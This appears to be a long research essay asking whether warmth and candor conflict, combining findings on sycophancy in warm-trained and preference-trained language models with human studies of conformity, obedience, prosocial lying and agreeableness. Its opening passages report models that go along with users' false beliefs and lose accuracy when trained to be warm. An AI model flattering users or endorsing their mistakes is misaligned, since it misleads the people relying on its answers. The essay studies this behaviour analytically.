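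The responses did not make this obvious. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. When just one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, the label favored that response only 10.6% of the time. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious examples did not help.

These results count against any account in which models learn sycophancy only from human writing, because most of the sycophancy here appeared during preference training. They also don't fit the usual explanation that raters reward agreement, since the labels didn't favor it. The sycophancy depended on which model had written the preferred responses. Human writing could still be part of the reason the large Qwen model became sycophantic.

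The warm-training experiment could have a similar weakness, because GPT-4o rewrote all of its training responses. Those responses might have carried traces of GPT-4o's sycophancy even where they preserved every fact. But GPT-4o also wrote the cold responses, and the cold models stayed accurate, so hidden transfer could explain the warm models' loss of accuracy only if it is stronger when GPT-4o writes warmly. Blank and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, the method closest to warm training, produced less than half of the increase.

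### Training on agreeable people's writing

If agreeable people's writing links warmth to inaccuracy, training a model on that writing should make the model less accurate. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing this. The researchers trained a model on 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores, and used it to steer the writing of short dialogues in which one speaker was high or low in a given trait. They then trained Llama-3-70B on the dialogues, using either ordinary fine-tuning or preference training that treated responses with the opposite trait level as worse. The table shows scores in percent.

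| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuned: agreeable | Fine-tuned: disagreeable | Preference-trained: agreeable | Preference-trained: disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.6 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 59.6 | 50.6 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| General reasoning | 54.0 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 34.9 | 49.1 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the agreeable version did better than the disagreeable one on all three tests. It scored about 4 points lower on TruthfulQA than the original, but the disagreeable version scored 7 points lower, so agreeableness probably wasn't the cause. With preference training, the agreeable version had the best TruthfulQA score in the table but by far the worst score on general reasoning.

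This is moderate evidence against the idea that an agreeable style makes a model worse at everything. It is much weaker evidence about candor, because none of the tests had a user state a false belief. A Facebook post usually isn't a reply to someone who has just made a mistake, so the posts may have contained few occasions to go along with one. The researchers also told each trained model which trait level to display during the tests. A model told to be disagreeable might do badly because it is acting uncooperative, which would make the agreeable version look better by comparison.

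### What studies of people can show about models

Psychologists have studied people's warmth and honesty for decades, but their findings may not apply directly to models. Personality surveys compare different people, while a model learns from which words appear together, so the link between warmth and honesty found in surveys can differ from the one a model learns.

Suppose Ana and Ben each write 100 replies to friends who have said something false. Ana writes 50 warm replies and Ben writes 25.

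| | Warm replies | Of these, gave way | Cool replies | Of these, gave way | Gave way overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 10 (20%) | 30% |
| Ben | 25 | 15 (60%) | 75 | 15 (20%) | 30% |
| Both | 75 | 35 (47%) | 125 | 25 (20%) | 30% |

Ana is the warmer person, but she gives way as often as Ben. A survey of many people like Ana and Ben would find no relation between warmth and candor. A diary study, which follows the same people from one message to the next, would find that both give way more often when they write warmly. A model trained on all 200 replies would learn that 47% of warm replies give way, compared with 20% of cool ones. Making that model warmer would make it give way more often, even though warmer people give way no more often than others.

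The diary study still wouldn't show that warmth *causes* people to give way. Perhaps Ben writes warmly mostly to grieving friends, and nobody corrects a grieving friend about a date. The friend's grief would then explain both the tone and the silence. To find out whether warmth itself matters, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to feel or write warmly, while keeping the listener and the mistake the same. But a model trained only to predict text learns the association whatever its cause.

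Text can also misrepresent how people behave. Moderators of a support forum may delete blunt corrections, and novelists may write kind characters who never argue. Either could create an association in the training data that doesn't exist in private conversation.

Each explanation of the tradeoff therefore predicts something different about people. If kindness and truth conflict by nature, making people more compassionate in an experiment should make them less candid when the truth hurts, even if they know how to phrase criticism well. The added compassion shouldn't affect their answers to neutral questions.

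The human-writing account would be strongest if people who reply warmly to someone who is mistaken go along with the mistake more often in ordinary text, but people randomly assigned to write warmly are just as candid as anyone else. The link between warmth and going along would then come from custom or circumstance. The text alone can't settle this, because a true conflict between kindness and candor would produce the same link.

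The preference-data account would be strongest if people were as truthful in warm replies as in cool ones, both in experiments and in ordinary text, but readers still preferred replies that agreed with them. Models could hardly have learned the link from writing that didn't contain it, so the ratings would be the most likely source.

Most of the available research compares agreeable people with less agreeable ones, so it is only indirect evidence about models. Models could have learned the link from human writing even if agreeable people are just as truthful as others, as they would from Ana and Ben. If agreeable people are less truthful, a model could learn that only to the extent that their agreeableness shows in their wording.

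## Whether agreeable people conform more

Agreeable people want harmony, so they should find it harder to contradict a group that is unanimously wrong. If they do conform more often than other people, niceness and error are linked in human behavior, and models could have learned that link from what people write as well as from stereotypes.

To test whether agreeable people conform more, psychologists usually use a task that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A participant sits among people who seem to be fellow volunteers but work for the experimenter. Everyone says aloud which of three lines is as long as a reference line. On some trials the actors all name the same wrong line, and the participant, who answers near the end, has to repeat it or contradict them. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of these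 trials, and that the average error rate in 44 close replications was 25%.

### Yielding and being persuaded

A participant who repeats the group's wrong answer may still see which line matches, but hide her judgment because she wants to be accepted. Psychologists call this normative influence. Or she may decide that so many people are unlikely to be wrong, and come to believe the wrong answer herself. This is called informational influence, because she uses other people's answers as evidence.

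Private answers help to show whether people believe the majority or are only going along with it. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds followed the majority more when they spoke in front of the others than when they pointed in private. In another experiment, young children repeated adults' wrong answers about which line was longest, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest one to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

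*Preschoolers' conformity (and its motivation) is linked to own and parents' personalities* (Hellmer et al., 2018) reports a study of 59 children aged three and a half that looked for personality differences in both kinds of conformity. The children watched a video of four adults giving wrong answers about which of two animals had more dots, and an eye tracker recorded where each child looked. A child who gave the adults' answer but looked at the correct animal had probably yielded, while one who looked at the wrong animal had probably believed them. Less extraverted and more open children were more likely to have believed the adults. The researchers reported no link with agreeableness, but a study this small would probably have missed any correlation much below 0.36.

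### The line task in Bern

Franzen and Mader ran the largest of the line experiments that also measured personality. They recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and analyzed the results of 202. Each participant sat with five actors and judged ten sets of lines, and the actors gave the wrong answer on six. On those six sets, 33% of participants' answers matched the actors' wrong answer. Many participants presumably conformed on some sets but not others.

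Franzen and Mader paid about half of the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of 20 francs for taking part. The paid participants answered wrongly 25% of the time. Someone who sincerely believed the group would have had no reason to change an answer for a franc, so some unpaid participants probably knew the right answer and withheld it. Some lines were close in length, so the payment may also have made people look harder. Nobody judged the lines without actors present, so the experiment can't show how many errors people would have made alone.

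The participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the actors' answers, which varied at random between groups. When the actors favored more power for trade unions, 72% of participants also favored it, compared with 29% when the actors opposed it. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. These questions have no correct answers, but telling people what they want to hear is close to what a sycophantic model does.

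Franzen and Mader tested whether personality affected how many wrong answers each person gave about the lines. People who scored higher on openness conformed less. Agreeableness had no statistically significant effect, and neither did extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism, intelligence or self-esteem. The need for approval also had no significant effect in the sample as a whole.

The result for agreeableness is less decisive than it looks, because the questionnaire had only two questions per trait. If the true correlation were 0.20 and half of the variation in agreeableness scores were noise, the measured correlation would be about 0.14, and a study of 202 people would detect it only about half the time. The analysis also controlled for need for approval, which would hide part of the effect if agreeable people conform because they want approval. Still, a strong effect would probably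 have shown up. The researchers didn't report a similar test for the political questions, where agreeableness might matter more.

### Agreeableness as part of a composite

Other researchers have found larger effects by combining agreeableness with other traits. Agreeable people also tend to be conscientious and low in neuroticism, and in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity*, DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002) give the name Stability to what these traits share. They used questionnaires from 245 university students and 222 other people, mostly from Toronto, to estimate how strongly Stability predicted conformity. The estimates were 0.98 for the students and 0.69 for the others, on a scale where 1 would usually mean a perfect link.

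These very high figures come from two questionnaires about lying, gossiping, cheating and littering, not from observing how people behave in groups. DeYoung and colleagues counted people as conforming if they denied doing such things. They argue that the answers mostly reflect real adherence to social norms, and they cite earlier experiments in which people with high scores on such scales were more responsive to what others expect. But when Franzen and Mader added a similar scale to their analysis of the line task, it had no significant effect.

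The students' scores on narrower traits also make the result hard to read as evidence of untruthfulness. Of the six facets of agreeableness on the NEO inventory, Straightforwardness had the strongest correlation with the main conformity scale, at 0.54, compared with 0.30 for Compliance. People who said they were frank also tended to say they didn't lie, which doesn't suggest that they hide their opinions. Self-rated warmth had little to do with conformity in this sample, even as the researchers defined it. The NEO inventory's Warmth facet, which belongs to extraversion, had correlations of 0.09 and 0.17 with the two conformity scales, and these fell to −0.20 and −0.05 among people with similar scores on the Stability traits.

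Kosloff, Irish and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing relationships between conformity and meta-traits in an Asch-like paradigm*, tested whether Stability predicts conforming behavior. Students rated how funny some unfunny cartoons were, 103 of them alone and 102 among actors who rated the cartoons highly. Students gave much higher ratings among the actors, especially if they were high in Stability. Capuano and Chekroun (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, report a correlation of 0.34 between Stability and conformity, so Stability accounted for about 12% of the variation in conformity between people.

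That doesn't show how much agreeableness contributed. In DeYoung and colleagues' student sample, the three traits correlated with one another at about 0.38 on average. With correlations of that size, an equally weighted composite would correlate at 0.34 with conformity if each trait correlated with it at 0.26, or if agreeableness had no correlation with it and the other two had about 0.39 each. Franzen and Mader's summary of the cartoon study lists high agreeableness among the traits of people who conformed, which suggests that it contributed but doesn't show how well it would predict conformity on its own.

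Humor is also a matter of taste. Laughter in a room can make a cartoon seem funnier, so some participants may have sincerely changed their minds, while others may have just been polite.

### Obedience on a game show

The clearest behavioral result for agreeableness itself concerns obedience to an authority rather than conformity to a group. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. A French team later staged a version as the pilot for a television game show. The participant asked a contestant questions and had to give a stronger shock for each wrong answer, in steps of 20 volts up to 460. The contestant, an actor, got most of the answers wrong. The contestant cried out and begged to stop, while the host urged the participant to continue.

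In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015), interviewers telephoned participants about eight months after a Milgram-style experiment, for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll. Sixty-six people rated themselves on 40 adjectives covering the Big Five. More agreeable people had given stronger shocks (a correlation of 0.26), and so had more conscientious people (0.34). The correlations for neuroticism, extraversion and openness were close to zero.

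When the researchers analyzed all five traits together, agreeableness still predicted obedience, so its link to obedience wasn't just due to conscientiousness. Low neuroticism, the remaining part of Stability, didn't contribute. This is better evidence for an effect of agreeableness itself than the cartoon study provides, but the sample is small. The correlation of 0.26 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.47, so agreeableness might explain anywhere from almost none of the differences in obedience to about 22% of them, with a best estimate of 7%. With a correlation of 0.26, about 58% of the more agreeable half of people would typically also be in the more obedient half, compared with 50% by chance.

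Another doubt is that the interviews came after the experiment, so giving or refusing the shocks could have changed how people saw themselves. Bègue and colleagues think this is unlikely, since personality is fairly stable and eight months had passed.

Compassion should have made agreeable participants stop, because the contestant was begging them to. If they continued more often anyway, the likelier reason is politeness, the other side of agreeableness, which would make them want to avoid a scene with the host. Bègue and colleagues didn't measure compassion and politeness separately, so this is only an interpretation.

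Other research on obedience is mixed. Bègue and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange in which participants could obey an unethical request, refuse it or report it. None of the standard personality measures distinguished those who obeyed from those who didn't.

### How much agreeableness explains

| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Result for agreeableness | Variation explained |
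|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franzen and Mader | 202 | Behavior: wrong answers about lines | No significant effect | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Kosloff and colleagues | 205, of whom 102 faced a group | Behavior: ratings of cartoons | 0.34, for Stability as a whole | About 12%, for Stability |
| Bègue and colleagues | 66 | Behavior: strength of shocks | 0.26 | About 7% |
| Hellmer and colleagues | 59 children | Behavior: spoken answers and gaze | No link reported | Unknown |
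| DeYoung and colleagues, students | 245 | Self-report: denying minor misconduct | 0.31 to 0.42 | 10% to 18% |
| DeYoung and colleagues, others | 222 | Self-report: denying minor misconduct | 0.22 and 0.23 | About 5% |

The behavioral studies suggest that agreeable people conform slightly more, with agreeableness probably explaining a few percent of the differences in conformity between people. The link looks stronger in questionnaires, where the same person supplies both scores, and in the composite, where other traits may account for part of it.

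Some of the link may also come from how agreeableness is measured, since scales such as the NEO inventory count compliance as part of it. Psychologists included compliance in the concept from the start, as Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, and people closely associate the two when they describe character. Bègue and colleagues mention a study of 100 horses in which the trait most like human agreeableness included obedience. Their own adjective checklist has no separate compliance facet, so this problem affects their result less.

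The largest experiments suggest that the link comes from trust in other people more than from fear of disapproval. Eck (2021), in *Data, data-analysis scripts, and research materials from the article*, summarizes three experiments with 7,404 participants in total. Agreeable people were more likely to follow a social norm, apparently because they trusted others more, while open people were less likely to, apparently because they thought more independently. With that many participants, even a very weak tendency would be statistically significant. But if trust is the reason, agreeable people may sincerely believe the group, which would make their judgment less accurate when the group is wrong without making them less candid. An earlier persuasion study that Bègue and colleagues cite is consistent with this. In it, agreeable people changed their views more than others did, whether the arguments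 were good or bad.

The situation usually matters far more than personality. On the game show, 81% of participants obeyed to the end in the standard version, compared with 28% when the host left the stage, though only seven people took part in that version. Capuano and Chekroun reviewed 48 articles published since 2004 and concluded that conformity depends mainly on external factors, such as who belongs to the majority and the kind of question being asked. People conform more to groups they identify with and less when they have a strong moral conviction about the question.

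Language models seem to exaggerate the connection. Shah and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 among one model's characters, far higher than any in the behavioral research on people. The figures aren't fully comparable, because each character responded to thousands of opinions, which averages out the noise that weakens correlations in a single laboratory session. Even so, the pattern in people's actual behavior is fairly weak, so the model more likely picked up such a strong correlation from fiction, stereotypes and assistant training.

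Conformity may depend on a person's mood as well as their personality. Capuano and Chekroun describe two experiments by Ng and colleagues, in which 212 and 331 students recalled either a time they had felt grateful or a joyful or neutral memory. The students then compared colors or made shopping choices after learning what others had chosen. Those who had recalled feeling grateful conformed more, even though they answered in private, where nobody could disapprove. This suggests that a warm feeling toward others can make people more willing to believe them, whatever their usual personality. But gratitude is only one such feeling, and the people these students followed were not upset and had nothing to lose from hearing a different answer.

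## Whether warm people hold back or shade the truth

The conformity experiments mostly tested whether people would contradict a group about lines, cartoons or politics, where the truth would rarely have hurt anyone. Kindness is said to conflict with truth when the truth hurts. Psychologists have tested this more directly by having people tell the maker of a bad essay, dish or drawing what they think of it.

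Studies of warmth and honesty need to distinguish prosocial lies from selfish ones, such as misreporting a die roll to win money, and from staying silent, which withholds the truth without a lie. Warm people might tell more prosocial lies than others but fewer selfish ones, so a study that counted all lies together could find no difference.

### Cheating for money

The best evidence on selfish lies comes from Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, who reanalyzed 16 studies with 5,002 responses. In most of these studies, people tossed a coin or rolled a die in private and then reported whether they had won a small payment, usually 5 euros. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers knew how many people should have won by chance. If p is the chance of really winning and d is the share of people prepared to lie, then:

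P(reporting a win) = d + (1 − d)p

If a quarter of the participants should win and half say they did, a third were prepared to lie. Across all the studies, an estimated 26% or so were prepared to lie.

Heck and colleagues then estimated how the odds of being prepared to lie change when a person scores one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ) higher on a trait. An odds ratio below 1 means that people who score higher on the trait are less likely to be prepared to lie. The correlations in the table are rough conversions from the odds ratios.

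| Trait | Odds ratio | Approximate correlation | Odds ratio with Honesty-Humility and other traits included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | 0.53 | −0.33 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 0.75 | −0.16 | 0.97 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 0.91 | −0.05 | 1.09 |

Among people one standard deviation below average in Honesty-Humility, 38% were prepared to lie, compared with 15% of those one standard deviation above it. Big Five agreeableness was also associated with less lying, but the link disappeared once the analysis included Honesty-Humility, probably because the Big Five questionnaire was a short form of the NEO inventory, whose agreeableness scale includes honesty. HEXACO agreeableness had almost no relation to cheating.

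Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, checked whether this depended on the choice of questionnaire. They gave 1,916 people six measures of Big Five agreeableness and two chances to cheat, about five weeks apart. Several measures predicted less cheating, but none improved on a prediction from Honesty-Humility alone. Agreeable people therefore seem to cheat less only to the extent that they are also honest, and their friendliness makes little difference.

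### Flattering a stranger

Prosocial lies are harder to measure, because praise for bad work might be sincere. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017), in *Lying because we care*, dealt with this by having each participant rate a poor essay twice, first privately for the researchers and then after learning that the writer would see their feedback. The researchers counted any rise in the rating as a prosocial lie.

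Before doing this task in one of their studies, 139 online workers filled in questionnaires about how compassionate they usually are. More compassionate people tended to inflate their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.18. That would account for about 3% of the differences between people, and with so few participants the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.34.

*Who tells prosocial lies?* (Paul, Lee and Ashton, 2022) used a similar task to study the HEXACO traits, and had participants write comments on the essay as well as rate it. People high in Agreeableness told more prosocial lies, and their feedback was kinder and less truthful. They could have worded the truth gently in their comments, which a rating scale doesn't allow, but they were still less truthful.

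More surprisingly, people high in Honesty-Humility, who were the least likely to cheat for money, were slightly more likely to tell a prosocial lie by flattering a bad writer. But this link was no longer significant once the analysis included the other HEXACO traits, which left Agreeableness as the only significant predictor.

A replication with 324 participants makes even that less certain. Reinhardt, Mikesch and colleagues (2024), in *Close replication of Paul, Lee, and Ashton (2022)*, again found more prosocial lying among people high in either trait, but both links disappeared when they analyzed the two traits together. This can happen when two overlapping traits are each weakly related to the same behavior. Some nice people do seem to flatter more, but the replication doesn't show whether they are the patient ones or the modest, fair-minded ones.

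Honest people can be less likely to lie even when the lie would help someone else. *Cheating to benefit others?* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 775 people in Germany and 737 in Britain, in which a false report could win money for the participant, for another person or for someone in need. In Britain, people high in Honesty-Humility lied less in all three cases, even when the money would have gone to someone living below the poverty level. In Germany, the trait was barely linked to lying less when the money would have gone to a children's charity, but the differences in the link among the three cases were small enough to be chance.

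So the same kind of person may refuse to lie to get money for a poor stranger but add a few points to a weak essay. Perhaps people care more about hurting someone's feelings than about someone missing out on a bonus. Or perhaps they don't think of a generous mark as a lie, the way they would a false report about a coin.

### Generous marks and silence at work

Agreeable people also seem to be more lenient raters outside the laboratory. A 2015 meta-analysis by Harari and colleagues found that they tend to rate other people's job performance more favorably. An agreeable manager may sincerely think better of the staff, so the higher ratings don't necessarily show a loss of candor.

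The private ratings that Lupoli and colleagues collected suggest that compassionate people may give kinder feedback partly because they think better of the work. The most compassionate participants sent the writer an average rating of 50 out of 100, while the least compassionate sent 41. In private, the two groups had already rated the essay 44 and 37, so about four-fifths of the gap in the feedback existed before anyone had a reason to be nice. The exact share is uncertain because these were small groups at the two extremes. Still, without the private ratings, the whole gap would have looked like a difference in candor.

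The essay task can't measure silence, because every participant has to submit a rating. At work, a person with doubts about a plan can usually keep quiet. LePine and Van Dyne reported in 2001 that more agreeable people were more cooperative but spoke up less with suggestions for change. That makes sense for someone who values harmony, since suggesting a change usually also means criticizing whoever made the current arrangement. Experiments on lying may therefore understate how much agreeable people hold back, because they leave out silence, the easiest way to do it.

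### What compassion does to feedback

Comparing personalities can't show whether warmth itself makes people less candid, because compassionate people differ from others in many ways. Lupoli and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 396 students. Each student privately rated a weak graduate-school essay, then read a message from its writer. Half read that the writer's cousin and childhood best friend had died two days earlier, and the other half read about a trip to buy groceries. All the students then rated the essay again, this time for the writer to see.

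The researchers also gave the students a reason to be honest. They explained that the feedback would help the writer improve the essay before entering it in a contest for a small prize. The table shows the average ratings out of 100.

| The writer's message | Private rating | Rating sent to the writer | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's death | 24.9 | 30.3 | +5.4 |
| Grocery shopping | 27.0 | 29.1 | +2.1 |

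Students in both groups inflated their ratings, but by about 3.3 points more when the writer was grieving, a small to medium difference of 0.37 standard deviations. If you picked a student at random from each group, the one who had read about the death would have inflated the rating more about 60% of the time.

The two groups sent nearly the same ratings, but the students who later read about the death happened to have given slightly lower private ratings before learning of it. A rough correction for this difference reduces the effect only from 3.3 points to about 3.1.

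The students shaded the truth, but they still told a grieving writer that the essay deserved only about 30 out of 100. A chatbot that tells a sad user the Earth is flat goes much further, although a question with only one right answer leaves less room for shading.

The students reported that compassion made them care more about sparing the writer's feelings, but no less about giving honest feedback or helping the writer improve. In the study of online workers, compassionate people placed more importance on honesty than others did. These findings fit the idea that kindness competes with honesty when someone chooses what to say, even if they value honesty as much as ever.

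However, the wish to spare feelings explained little of the effect. In the experiment with students, that motive statistically accounted for only about 0.2 of the 3.3 points. Either people are bad at reporting why they inflate a rating, or compassion raises ratings mostly in some other way.

Reading about the death may have changed students' opinion of the essay, making them more forgiving of clumsy sentences they had disliked a few minutes earlier. Students who read about the death also rated the writer as more competent and were more optimistic about the writer's future in graduate school. The effect remained after a statistical adjustment for these impressions, but the students gave no second private rating after reading the message. The experiment therefore can't fully distinguish students who lied to be kind from students who had come to think better of the essay.

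Also, the students could only be kind by raising the rating. If they could have written "I'm so sorry about your cousin," they might have felt less need to express sympathy in points. The experiment therefore shows how compassion affects a rating that has to express both sympathy and a judgment of the essay, which is close to the situation that the polite speech model assumes.

### Lying for a charity

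Lupoli and colleagues also tested whether compassion makes people more dishonest in general. They showed some of 432 students photographs and a short film of people suffering, including malnourished children, and showed the rest neutral images. The students then judged whether each of 200 squares had more dots on the left or the right. Answering "right" earned ten times as much as answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. The money went to the student in one version of the task and to the Against Malaria Foundation in the other.

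Compassion increased lying only when the lie helped someone else. When the left side clearly had more dots, students in the charity version who had seen the suffering falsely answered "right" 63.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for those who had seen neutral images. When the students kept the money themselves, the rates were 53.8% and 57.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The increase of 6 points was only just statistically significant, but the contrast between the two versions was stronger. Warm training made language models less accurate even on trivia, where an error helps nobody. Compassion doesn't seem to affect people this way, since it left their selfish lies roughly unchanged and made no difference to their answers when "right" was true.

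The result suggests that compassionate people are more willing to say false things when they think it will do some good. It isn't evidence about painful truths specifically, because the students who lied for the charity weren't protecting anyone's feelings.

### Whom people choose to flatter

If people lie to prevent hurt, they should lie most to those the truth would hurt most. In *I Like the Food You Made!*, Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues (2022) showed 455 people in the United States photographs of a professionally made dish and a stranger's failed attempt at it. Participants had to tell the stranger that the attempt looked nice or that it did not. They believed the stranger would see their answer and that it might appear on social media.

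The researchers varied what participants knew about the cook. The table shows how many chose the flattering answer.

| | Cook wants to improve | Cook doesn't want to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Handles failure badly | 59% | 50% |
| Handles failure well | 36% | 40% |

People lied 55% of the time to a cook who took failure badly, compared with 38% for one who took it well. Whether the cook wanted to improve made almost no difference overall, although honest feedback is most useful to someone who does. People seem to have thought more about how the cook would feel than about how the cook could use the answer.

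Cantarero and colleagues expected participants to be most likely to lie to fragile cooks who didn't care about cooking. Instead, participants were most likely to lie to fragile cooks who wanted to improve. The researchers suggest that participants didn't want to discourage these cooks, but that may read too much into the data. The test they report as an interaction compares all four groups at once, so it mostly reflects the large effect of fragility. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that a pattern like this would arise by chance about one time in six.

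Unlike the essay experiments, the study asked participants whether they considered the flattering answer a lie. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 5.4, compared with 2.3 for the blunt answer, so at least in this study, people knew that the flattering answer was false.

The participants had only two answers to choose from, though, so they couldn't say something both kind and true, such as that the icing had gone wrong but the colors were lovely. The experiment also varied how fragile the cook was rather than how warm the participant was. It shows that ordinary people adjust their honesty to the listener, but not whether warmer people do so more.

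### Children and a sad artist

Children can show whether empathy leads to flattery because they haven't had decades of practice at being polite. According to earlier research, children begin telling polite lies at about three, and by about seven they lie more to an artist who is sad about a drawing than to one who isn't.

Thiede, Stengelin and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Causal Effects of Empathy on Children’s Prosociality in Politeness Dilemmas*, tried to raise empathy directly in 96 German children aged five to eight. An experimenter read illustrated stories with each child. She told half of the children how the characters felt and how those feelings affected her own, and talked to the others about objects in the pictures. On a 20-point test of empathy, the first group improved by about 1.5 points and the second group didn't improve.

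Each child then met a woman who said she was very sad because she had tried to make a good drawing and failed. She showed the child the drawing, which was bad, and asked whether it belonged on the pile of good drawings or the pile of bad ones. The researchers counted an answer of "good" as a polite lie. They also recorded whether the child said anything to cheer the woman up, whichever pile the child chose.

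The empathy lesson didn't increase lying. Of the children who had received it, 21% told a polite lie, compared with 33% of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what the conflict account predicts. With groups of this size, the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 5 percentage points. Encouragement was more common after the lesson, at 40% compared with 29%, but this difference could also be due to chance.

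Children who scored one standard deviation higher on empathy *before* the lesson had roughly twice the odds of encouraging the artist. But their empathy didn't predict whether they would lie. One would expect this pattern if warmth gives people a reason to comfort others but not to deceive them.

But the lesson was a weak test of causation. It used characters in stories and raised empathy only slightly, and every child then met the same sad artist. Before leaving the room, the experimenter also whispered that perhaps the child could think of something to make the artist feel better. That hint was so strong that a little extra empathy may not have mattered.

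Only 27% of the children lied, compared with up to 71% in the earlier study on which the task was based. Thiede and colleagues suggest that German norms of directness may partly explain this. If so, how often kind children lie depends partly on what the adults around them consider polite.

*Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points the other way. In the study, 109 Chinese children aged three to five hid prizes from an experimenter on behalf of an absent child. If they lied about where a prize was, the absent child won it. Children who were better at identifying other people's feelings lied more often, with a correlation of 0.29 after adjusting for age.

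But these lies won prizes and spared nobody's feelings, so they are more like lying for a charity than praising a bad drawing. Lying was linked to recognizing feelings, not sharing them, and children who understood that other people can hold false beliefs also lied more. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how well a child understands other minds, a skill that both kind and unkind deception require.

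### Passing feelings and lasting traits

The invented example of Ana and Ben showed how people could become less candid when they feel warm, even if warm people are no less candid than others. In a rough comparison using the essay studies, the effect of feeling warm is about the same size as the effect of being a warm person.

The message about the cousin's death raised students' reported compassion by about two standard deviations and their inflation of the rating by 0.37. Among the online workers, the correlation of 0.18 implies that two people two standard deviations apart in compassion would differ by about 0.36 in inflation. Reading one paragraph from a stranger thus increased inflation by about as much as the difference between a fairly cold person and a fairly compassionate one.

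That match is probably partly luck. The two studies used different essays and different kinds of people, and the estimate from the online workers is so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate. There is no good evidence that passing feelings have a stronger effect than lasting traits of the same relative size.

Feelings may still matter more in everyday life because they vary so much. If compassion is normally distributed, only about one pair of people in six differs by at least two standard deviations, but anyone can read a message about groceries and then, a minute later, one about a death. If people respond to sad messages as the students did, ordinary writing will contain many replies to unhappy people that are warmer and less frank than usual, and language models will learn from them.

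The experiment doesn't quite isolate the writer's warmth, though, because it also changed the listener's situation. A student who felt nothing might still follow a rule about going easy on the bereaved. But felt compassion predicted inflation even among students who had read about groceries, which suggests that the feeling matters as well as the rule.

The study also compared different students, so it gives an average effect and can't show whether most people shade the truth a little or a few people shade it a lot. To find out, researchers could ask the same people to write comments on several equally poor essays, some by writers in distress and some not. Independent readers would then rate each comment's warmth and guess from it how good the essay was. If each person's warmest comments also led to the most inflated guesses, warmth and shading would be correlated within individuals, and in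 writing, which is what models learn from.

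## Whether warm people judge less accurately

A manager who praises a weak report may know that it is weak. But warmth could also affect what people believe, so that they get things wrong even when they answer in private. That would be the closest human counterpart to a warm-trained model getting a trivia question wrong when nobody's feelings are at stake.

Kind people might generally know less or reason less well than others. Or they might judge most things well but misjudge people they care about, as a doctor might misjudge a patient they have treated for twenty years.

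### Agreeableness and mental ability

The largest review of personality and mental ability is *Of Anchors & Sails* by Stanek and Ones (2023), which combined results from research done between 1925 and 2013. Of the Big Five traits, agreeableness had the fewest and smallest links to ability. In the accompanying tables, *Personality-Intelligence Relations*, its correlation with general mental ability is −0.01, based on 375 results from 329,621 people. It varied somewhat between studies, but Stanek and Ones estimated that it would usually lie between −0.12 and 0.09.

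Their category of general verbal information, which is roughly general knowledge, is closest to the trivia questions that warm models got wrong more often. Agreeableness correlated with it at 0.01, across 23 results from 4,247 people. If models lost accuracy by imitating warm people who know less, agreeable people should have done worse in this category, but they didn't. Models could still have learned to be careless from chatty writing, because people who know the facts may not check them before posting a friendly comment.

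The results for narrower traits are less consistent. The correlations in the table are corrected for measurement error, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw ones. Project Talent was a very large survey of American high school students in 1960.

| Test | Agreeableness | Compassion | Compassion, without Project Talent | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | −0.01 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
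| Working out rules from examples | −0.02 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Vocabulary | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Knowledge of mathematics | −0.15 | 0.16 | No data | −0.16 |
| General science knowledge | −0.19 | No data | No data | −0.22 |

Compassion probably has little to do with ability. The second column shows a correlation of 0.26, but about 99% of the people behind that figure came from one survey, Project Talent. When Stanek and Ones left it out, in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, the correlation fell to −0.01, based on 16 results from 3,021 people. The same survey also produced most of the positive correlations between tidiness and knowledge. Perhaps brighter students described themselves more favorably, whatever the trait.

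The negative figures for politeness also depend on very few studies. Two samples, totaling 71,946 people, supplied all the politeness data on mathematics and general science, and probably nearly all of it on vocabulary and working out rules. Stanek and Ones suggest that holding back rude behavior uses mental resources, or that able people have less need to be polite. Neither explanation fits well with the lack of correlation between politeness and general mental ability, although that result comes from only 7,747 people. Agreeable people knew more about the life sciences (0.21), so some of these differences may reflect what people chose to study.

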